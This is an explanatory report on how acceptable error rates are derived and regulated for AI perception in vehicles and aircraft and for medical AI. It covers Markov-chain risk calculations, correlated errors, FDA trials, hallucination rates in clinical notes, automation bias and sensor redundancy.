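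Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, fed artificial errors into the open-source driving software Apollo. When the simulated car followed another vehicle, detecting it more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. When a pedestrian walked into the road, the software detected them in every frame but sometimes failed to match them to the person detected in the previous frame. It then could not estimate their speed, so it did not predict the collision or brake. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the software failed even with perfect perception, so no error limit for the detector could have prevented the failure.

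### From a confusion matrix to a probability

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the effect of errors from a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, the probability of each label the classifier can assign. In the paper's example, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15.

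Their car drives along a row of cells towards a point beside the pavement. It must stop just before that point if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. The method has three steps:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, for example a pedestrian.
2. For each position and speed of the car, and for each label, work out what the controller would do and which position and speed would follow.
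3. Give each of these transitions the probability of the label that causes it, taken from the confusion matrix. If two labels lead to the same result, add their probabilities.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. A standard program then adds up the probabilities of all the paths on which the car obeys the rule.

The effect of a wrong label depends on what the label is and when it occurs. A car that starts at top speed has to slow down at each of ten steps. The controller slows for other objects as well as for pedestrians, so confusing the two does no harm in the first nine steps, but the last label has to be right. Mistaking the pedestrian for an empty pavement at any step prevents a correct stop. The car therefore stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. The paper's figure of 0.895 is ten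 times too high.

A smaller chain can be worked out by hand (the figures are invented). A car moves two cells per step at full speed and one cell at half speed. It starts at full speed, six cells before a crossing where a pedestrian is standing. At each step the detector reports "pedestrian" (P) or "clear" (C). The car drops one speed level after a P or rises one after a C, up to full speed, and then moves. Once it has stopped, it stays where it is. The detector misses the pedestrian with probability m at each step. The car stops in time after only four sequences of reports:

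| Reports | Probability | If m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P P | (1 − m)² | 0.8100 |
| C P P | m(1 − m)² | 0.0810 |
| C C P P | m²(1 − m)² | 0.0081 |
| P C P P | m(1 − m)³ | 0.0729 |
| **Car stops in time** | **1 − 3m² + 2m³** | **0.9720** |

With a detector miss rate of 10%, the car drives into the crossing on 2.8% of approaches. With the same detector, this rises to 10.9% if the car starts only four cells away and falls to 1.1% if it starts six cells away but at half speed.

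False alarms obey the same formula. If the crossing is empty and the detector wrongly reports a pedestrian with probability f at each step, the car stops for nobody with probability 3f² − 2f³. Developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian:

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Error rate on a balanced test set | Drives into the crossing | Stops for nobody |
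|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 10.4% |

The detectors in the first and last rows have the same error rate on a test set with equal numbers of occupied and empty crossings, but a vehicle using the first is almost 90 times as likely to drive into an occupied crossing.

The last row is not always the best choice. If a pedestrian is present on one approach in 100, then over about 16,000 approaches, moving from the third row to the fourth prevents one failure and causes about 1,200 extra stops when no pedestrian is there. On a shuttle with standing passengers, those stops could do more harm than the failure. Badithela and colleagues likewise conclude that a developer cannot satisfy every rule by minimising only misses or only false alarms.

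### A vision network that steers a taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a real network, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and the angle of its heading from that line. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

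Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They sorted the estimates into five positions and three headings, and counted the network's errors on 11,108 images. The network chose the correct position for 62% of images and the correct heading for 70%. It recognised 96% of headings to the left but only 52% of headings to the right.

They also tested a runtime guard, which rejects images that the network will probably get wrong. They derived its rules from patterns of activity inside the network that had accompanied errors on a separate set of images. The guard rejects 18% of images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, but it stops after ten rejections in a row. On the images that pass, accuracy rises to 66% for position and 76% for heading.

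The model code that they published gives these probabilities for the first three steering decisions, starting on the centre line and heading straight:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but halves the risk, because the small reductions in error at each step multiply. Almost all of the risk of leaving the taxiway comes from one path through the chain. The controller has a 27% chance of steering right when it should go straight, mainly because the network often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. It then has a 20% chance of failing to correct the turn, and a 17% chance of failing again. The probability of all three errors is 0.27 × 0.20 × 0.17, or about 0.009. With the guard, the three probabilities fall to 24%, 15% and 11%,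 and their product to about 0.004. Developers can also see from this path that they should first collect more images of aircraft heading right.

These risks cover three decisions, and they grow as the aircraft taxis further. The program can calculate the risks for about thirty decisions in a fraction of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also wanted confidence intervals, because a table based on a finite number of images is uncertain, but their software could not produce the intervals for more than three decisions within two hours.

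### When one error makes the next more likely

For a given position of the car or aircraft, both Markov chains treat errors in successive images as independent, as Pai's formula did for the twelve images of a sign. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis needs images drawn independently from conditions that do not change over time, and they call relaxing this assumption challenging but important. The guard relies on the same assumption. In the model, a new image passes with the usual probability of 82% even after nine rejections, so ten rejections in a row almost never happen, but in practice low sun in the lens could spoil all ten images.

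Suppose the detector in the small chain still misses the pedestrian in 10% of looks overall, but after one miss it has a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian again on the next look. The chance of driving into the crossing then rises from 2.8% to 9.0%.

The discrepancy is much larger for longer runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, the chance that the detector misses the vehicle in 14 given consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. If errors are linked as just described, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

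One remedy is to add the cause of the errors to the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for TaxiNet, which recognises the heading in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A single table for both mixes the two rates, as if the light changed at random from one image to the next. Watson and colleagues use separate tables and keep the light the same along each stretch of taxiway. They can also calculate an upper limit on the risk when the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown. However, they still treat errors within each stretch as independent, so the method covers only the causes that an engineer has thought of and has images for.

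Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address two other weaknesses. A confusion matrix from limited data may be too optimistic, and one entry may cover a range of distances over which the detector's performance changes. They replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both, and calculate the worst case. In simulated emergency braking with the object detector YOLO11, their safety estimates stayed cautious, unlike those of simpler models. But each output in their model depends only on the current state and noise, so the intervals do not allow for linked errors.

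### Simulating errors that last

Some researchers build the memory into the simulation with a perception error model, which statistically imitates the sensors and network together. The model takes the true positions of all objects, removes or shifts some of them as the real system would, and passes the result to the actual driving software. This takes much less computation than generating realistic camera images, and it includes the software's reaction, which a table of errors leaves out.

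The 2020 experiments with Apollo used a model with two settings, the share of time for which the car detects an object and the average length of a gap in detection, so the researchers could vary the gaps separately from the miss rate. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, learned the settings from 1,000 recorded driving scenes. They divided the car's surroundings into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, with four levels of visibility. For each combination, they estimated how likely Apollo's perception was to find or lose an object and how far it misplaced the object.

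They then simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, 500 times for each set of sensors. With a camera alone, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, which measures distance by laser, it never did. The two systems detected the pedestrian at similar rates, so a limit on the miss rate alone would have accepted the camera system. But the camera system put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the software did not predict the collision. When there was also a vehicle ahead, the camera-only figure fell to 59%, because the software drove more slowly with two obstacles in view.

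A perception error model is valid only if the car behaves the same way with the model as it would with the real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that proving this for a model learned from real data requires physical tests, and that comparing error statistics is easier but less convincing. Their recordings also have labels only every half second, so the model cannot represent gaps as short as the 0.4 seconds that caused crashes in the motorway simulation. The model's memory goes back only one step, and it has no record of what anyone is wearing. If the real detector never finds people in dark coats, the model will therefore still show them being detected after a while.

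### Training against the dangerous errors

If a few errors cause most of the harm, developers can concentrate on reducing those. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate for each situation and each possible error how much harm is likely to follow. To be cautious, they can average over only the worst outcomes instead of all of them. They use the result in two ways. During training, they add a penalty for risky errors to the usual penalty for inaccuracy. They also collect more training images of situations in which an error makes a large difference:

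weight of a situation = risk with the worst error − risk with no error

A situation in which a crash is unavoidable has a low weight, since better perception would not prevent the crash. Situations with just enough time to react have the highest weights.

The main test used a camera system that looks for other aircraft and tells its own aircraft to climb or descend. In each of 1,000 simulated encounters, the two aircraft would nearly collide if neither reacted. Compared with ordinary training, the extra penalty alone reduced near-collisions slightly, the choice of training images alone reduced them by 33%, and both together reduced them by 37%. In a smaller test, a network tracked a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright. When the network had only 50 training examples, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 152 steps if the examples were random, and for the full 500 if they came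 from the risky situations.

The choice of data accounted for most of the improvement, which is convenient because it requires no change to the network. The method ignores false alarms, which Corso and colleagues assume do not affect the risk of collision, although a needless climb could be dangerous in crowded airspace. It also assumes that errors depend only on the current situation, so it doesn't suit systems that combine information over time. Corso and colleagues stress that the method offers no safety guarantee and that the finished system still needs separate testing.

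Since 2025, several groups have proposed scores that give dangerous errors more weight. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and considers only visible objects that affect the planned route. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors about objects and lanes in one safety score. None of these scores is a probability of harm, so a manufacturer cannot compare them directly with a limit such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

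Some evidence suggests that such scores track safety better than the usual ones. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the most common detection score had a correlation of 0.70 with collisions in simulation, where 1 would be perfect. A score that also checks whether the detector covers the whole object and does not place it too far away had a correlation of 0.93. Liao and colleagues developed the second score themselves, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

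They also retrained SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path, with a penalty that gives more weight to the side of an object facing the car. The collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but the network's standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A regulator who required a detection score of at least 52% would have approved the original network and rejected the one with fewer collisions. The test used recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the car, so it is weak evidence of the collision rate on a real road.

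## How are error limits set for medical AI?

Medicine has a method for stating how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and regulators can require a trial to show that a product stays within its error limits. A team building a pedestrian detector, by contrast, can choose its settings without stating how many needless stops it would accept to avoid missing one pedestrian.

A medical test has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, so a sensitivity of 90% means that it misses 10% of them. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, so a specificity of 90% means a false alarm for 10% of them. Suppose 10,000 people take a test that developers can set in two ways (the figures are invented):

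| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed if 1% are ill | False alarms if 1% are ill | Missed if 20% are ill | False alarms if 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 | 200 | 800 |
| Strict | 80% | 97% | 20 | 297 | 400 | 240 |

An overall error rate is a poor limit for a rare disease. If 1% of the people tested are ill, the cautious setting is wrong for 10% of people and the strict setting for about 3%. A test that declared everyone healthy would be wrong for only 1%, but it would be useless because it would miss everyone who is ill.

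If 1% of people are ill, changing from the strict setting to the cautious one finds 10 more ill people but adds 693 false alarms, or about 69 for each extra person found. If 20% are ill, the same change adds only 2.8 false alarms for each extra person found.

### How many false alarms is one miss worth?

Many doctors can say how likely a disease must be before they would act, even though few could say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means doing a biopsy when the probability of such a cancer is above 10%.

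Call this threshold p. For a patient whose risk is exactly p, acting and waiting are equally good, so the expected harms must be equal:

p × harm of a miss = (1 − p) × harm of a false alarm

A miss is therefore (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 4 at a threshold of 20%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. It is also the largest number of extra false alarms worth accepting to find one more case. At a disease rate of 1%, the cautious setting in the table is better only for someone whose threshold is below about 1.4%. At a rate of 20%, it is better for anyone whose threshold is below 26%.

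Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number, where n is the number of people tested:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Vickers and colleagues imagine a group of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer. A second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so out of 100 men it flags 4 of the 10 with such a cancer and 9 of the 90 without. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03. The test is worth as much as finding three cancers per 100 men without a single needless biopsy. The same formula can be applied to a biopsy for every man:

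| Doctor acts at a risk of | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for every man |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 |

A test that misses 60% of cancers is better than biopsying everyone if the doctor's threshold, the risk of cancer at which they would order a biopsy, is 10%, but worse if it is 5%. No single limit on the miss rate suits both doctors. The threshold also varies between patients, since a father of young children may want any lethal cancer found early, while an older man may prefer to avoid an invasive procedure. A regulator who approves one product for all these patients has to choose a range of thresholds. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues consider anything above 20% unreasonable, and 2% or 3% hard to justify because the procedure is painful and can cause sepsis.

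They also argue that statistical significance matters little when choosing between reasonable options, because the option with the highest expected benefit is the best choice even if the evidence is weak. This is sound advice for a doctor who has to choose today. But a regulator can wait and has to guard against results that look good by chance, so it has good reason to ask the developer to fix a limit in advance and run a trial large enough to test it.

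### A limit fixed before the trial

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to diagnose patients without a clinician interpreting the images. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit, while a miss can delay treatment by a year or more.

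*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that the manufacturer paid for and designed with advice from the FDA. The trial plan set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but the system would pass if the results ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

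Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The system flagged 173 of these 198 people and cleared 556 of the other 621. After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

For sensitivity, only the best estimate exceeded the 85% goal, although Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals. The confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. The limit the system had to meet with statistical confidence was therefore one missed patient in every four who had the disease.

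To see what the different figures mean, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people with diabetes have the disease. That is about the rate among trial participants whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar.

| | Missed | False alarms | Needless referrals avoided per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit (75% and 77.5%) | 500 | 1,800 | 12 |
| Goal (85% and 82.5%) | 300 | 1,400 | 22 |
| Trial result (87.2% and 90.7%) | 256 | 744 | 28 |

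The last column compares the system with referring everyone to a specialist, which would miss nobody if the specialists were perfect. A health service that considers a miss as bad as 20 needless referrals should reject a system that only just meets the lower limit, but accept one that meets the goal.

Many patients never see a specialist, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Specialists also miss cases. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. A lower limit of 75% therefore looks reasonable, provided that the patients the system flags actually go to the specialist.

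The missed cases were also mostly the less urgent ones. Photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the system missed one of them. When the researchers added a scan that measures retinal thickness, they counted 51 such people, of whom the system had missed four.

Incomplete results could have hidden further errors. The experts had no complete grading for 40 participants, so Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated as if the system had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which still passes. The main analysis also left out 33 people whose photographs the software rejected, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would give a sensitivity of about 83%, although a clinic that refers everyone with unusable photographs would not miss them.

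Anyone setting a sensitivity limit also has to specify how to determine who is ill. An almost identical version of the system had scored 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts judged the same images as the software. In the trial, the experts had wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by specialists, and could see disease that the software's images did not show. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* cites a Dutch study in which the system's sensitivity in the same patients was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. The system would have met a limit of 85% under the first scheme but not the second.

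### How much worse is still acceptable?

When AI changes an existing practice, the natural requirement is that results not get worse. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so before seeing any results, researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration they will tolerate. The new method passes only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a deterioration larger than the margin.

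The Swedish MASAI trial used such a margin for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score of up to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this reduced reading work by 44%.

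The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew afterwards. The margin was 20%, so the rate with AI divided by the rate without it had to be below 1.20, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

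The MASAI trial met its non-inferiority margin, but the same data would not have met a margin of 15%. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI. The trial did not show that AI reduces these cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase.

A margin of 20% of the control group's rate is 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. By choosing it, the researchers accepted in advance that they might endorse a method that resulted in almost that many extra interval cancers. Whether 35 is too many is a value judgement rather than a statistical question. It depends on how much worse a late diagnosis is than an early one, and on how much the health service gains by saving the time of radiologists, who are scarce in several countries. Money and time also influence the choice of margin, since a 10% margin would have required almost four times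 as many women.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported reading therefore found more cancers at the same rate of false alarms, so nobody had to decide how many false alarms an additional detected cancer was worth. However, sensitivity here means the share of known cancers that were found at screening rather than later as interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 instead of 5.0), but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been noticed within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is a kind of false alarm that specificity does not count. The European expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small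 and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help to show whether the panel is right.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA has no general scale of permitted error rates like the one in aviation. A manufacturer with a new type of device must show that it is safe and effective, as IDx did with its trial. Later devices of the same type can take a shorter route, called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* notes that IDx-DR became such a reference product, and the FDA has since found retinopathy software from other companies substantially equivalent.

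This resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as an existing one. Both avoid the need to agree on an absolute limit. But small tolerated differences can add up. If each of three successive products missed 20% more patients than the one before, the third would miss 73% more than the original. Comparing every new product with a fixed standard would prevent this.

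Equivalence can also make a clinical trial unnecessary. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that guides people with type 2 diabetes through changes in their insulin dose. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from their doctor's plan, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares the app with an older insulin-dosing product and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The evidence consisted of software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

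The summary contains limits for later updates, which the company may make without a new application if it follows an agreed plan. Every software test must pass, the rate of wrong unit conversions must be zero, and data that arrive by a new route must exactly match manually entered values. Such limits suit a fixed algorithm because engineers can check it against a specification. The summary gives no permitted error rate for the language model's conversation with the patient. If a patient said "one fifteen" and the model recorded 150, the algorithm would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number.

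For AI devices in general, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit, but it was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explicitly sets no policy. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the examples that Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists from the paper, advice on a cream for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Unnecessary alarm also counts as harm, so software could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department.

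The FDA has suggested testing generative AI medical devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standardised examinations followed by checks under more realistic conditions. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency as suggesting that the pass mark could be either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". These could be very different limits. For diabetic retinopathy, the middle result of the three studies of ophthalmologists was a sensitivity of 34%, far below the 75% that IDx-DR had to exceed. The median-clinician standard is also looser than the Copenhagen radiology staff wanted, since they expected AI to make fewer errors than their colleagues.

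Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) objects that the FDA discusses how to assess these devices without explaining how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for software whose outputs vary. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require. Both objections are fair, because the two-way scale ranks devices by risk without specifying how many errors are acceptable.

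The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict and costs manufacturers less. But patients would suffer the errors that the monitoring found. The exchange is easier to defend for advice about a rash than for insulin, where a single error can do serious harm before anyone notices it. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

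### Error rates of language models

Sensitivity and specificity require a yes-or-no answer. A language model that writes up a consultation can invent a symptom and leave out an allergy in the same note, so researchers have to choose what to count.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a clinician review of almost 13,000 sentences from notes written by a language model. About 1.5% of the sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those inventions were serious, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%, chance of containing at least one invention and about an 18% chance of containing a serious one. If errors cluster, fewer notes are affected, but each affected note contains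 more of them.

Error rates also depend on who uses the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they normally would. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But some of the failures occurred because people left out important details or did not follow the model's suggestions, which a more knowledgeable model alone would not correct. An error limit based on examination questions would not have detected most of these failures.

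The FDA has not set a numerical limit for either kind of error. It avoided setting one for UpDoc by clearing a product whose language model does not calculate the dose.

### Will a clinician catch the errors?

Developers often argue that a high error rate is tolerable because a doctor makes the final decision, but this holds only if doctors judge independently of the software. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and an independent doctor overlooks a fifth of those errors, errors get through in only 2% of cases.

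In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. At these rates, if software is wrong in 10% of cases, the least experienced would let through its errors in 8% of all cases and the most experienced in 5.5%, compared with 2% if they were still correct 80% of the time.

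Language models have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with a model's advice. All of them had been trained to use AI, but those who received advice with planted errors in half of the cases scored 73%, while those who received advice without planted errors scored 85%. Good software makes errors less often than the software in these experiments did. Doctors who use it have fewer errors to catch, but a doctor who has seen it get 500 cases right also has less reason to doubt the next one.

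A manufacturer should therefore not lower its estimated error rate by assuming that an attentive doctor will catch the software's mistakes. It can measure the doctor and the software together, which the FDA's discussion paper also considers. MASAI did this by having a radiologist read every mammogram and applying the margin to the cancers that both had missed. Measuring them together matters most for cancers that the software scores low. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the other 13%, with a reassuring score from the software.

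## How far can redundancy and runtime checks relax the error limit?

A doctor who checks a program's output provides redundancy, and so can a second machine. Suppose a car has two detectors that each miss one object in 1,000, and it brakes if either reports something. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million (0.001 × 0.001), so the pair performs as well as one much better detector.

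Suppose that a single cause, such as low sun, accounts for 10% of each detector's misses and always makes both detectors miss the same object. That cause alone makes both detectors miss one object in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001), which is 100 times the one in a million expected if their misses were independent. Engineers call this kind of shared miss a common-cause failure.

The shuttle's detector, in the earlier example, is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 200,000. Two independent detectors could each miss about one in 450 and still meet that limit together. If 10% of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, each may miss only about one in 20,000, so adding the second detector relaxes the limit tenfold instead of about 450-fold.

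A third detector hardly helps if the sun blinds all three, and it forces the designer to choose a voting rule. Suppose each detector also reports an object that isn't there on one occasion in 1,000, and a common cause again accounts for 10% of these false alarms:

| The car brakes if | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, 10% shared | False alarms, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
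| any detector reports an object | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 in 1,000 |
| two of the three do | 3 in a million | 3 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| all three do | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 2.8 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If all the detectors miss the same one object in 10,000, no voting rule can bring the miss rate below that. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measures this limit without assuming a particular voting rule. The share of objects that at least one detector gets right is an upper bound on what any vote can achieve, and the share that all detectors get right is a lower bound. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, the upper bound is two thirds and the lower bound is one third. The upper bound is optimistic because reaching it takes a rule that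 always picks the detector that is right.

### Why learned components share errors

When two teams train networks on the same public images, both networks are affected by the same gaps and wrong labels in the data. Some inputs, such as a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van, are hard even for networks trained on separate data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the insurance industry, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found correlated errors throughout their tests, particularly between models with similar algorithms, the same training data or a common foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). They expect the correlations to grow as more developers rely on the same foundation models.

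Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the redundancy argument directly. They trained networks to classify small pictures and handwritten characters, and varied how much the networks had in common. Even the most diverse networks, with different training data, architectures and starting weights, had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always fail together. If two detectors have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation r, then:

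chance that both miss = p² + r · p · (1 − p)

At p = 0.001 and r = 0.60, about six objects in 10,000 get past both detectors, so the second detector removes only 40% of the misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for failing together. The penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a toy version of different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match the benefit of independence. These were small academic tasks with much higher error rates than a car could tolerate, so 0.60 is not an estimate for real vehicles, but it does show that separate training is poor evidence of independence.

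Using conventional software as a second channel doesn't avoid the problem of correlated failures if AI writes that software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 AI-written programs on a million test inputs. More than half never failed, but the programs did not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions gave a useful but only threefold reduction in the average number of failures, from about 387 to 131.

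### The case for separate sensors

The best-known argument for redundancy in self-driving cars comes from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they aim for at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Testing a system directly against that goal would take more than a billion hours of driving, as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

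They propose three subsystems that rely on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They don't require full independence. Instead, they assume that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

P(both fail) ≤ c · P(first fails) · P(second fails)

There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, missed dangers and false alarms. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most 6cp². With c = 1, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows each subsystem about one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. Testers could then check each subsystem separately with roughly 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹.

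Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify a small c by the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera is impaired by bad weather but not confused by metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera misses objects, while the lidar may report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light. Since the argument counts misses and false dangers separately, these two errors don't add up to a majority for either mistake. If fog did produce false dangers in two subsystems, the car would already be driving slowly, so an emergency stop would do little harm.

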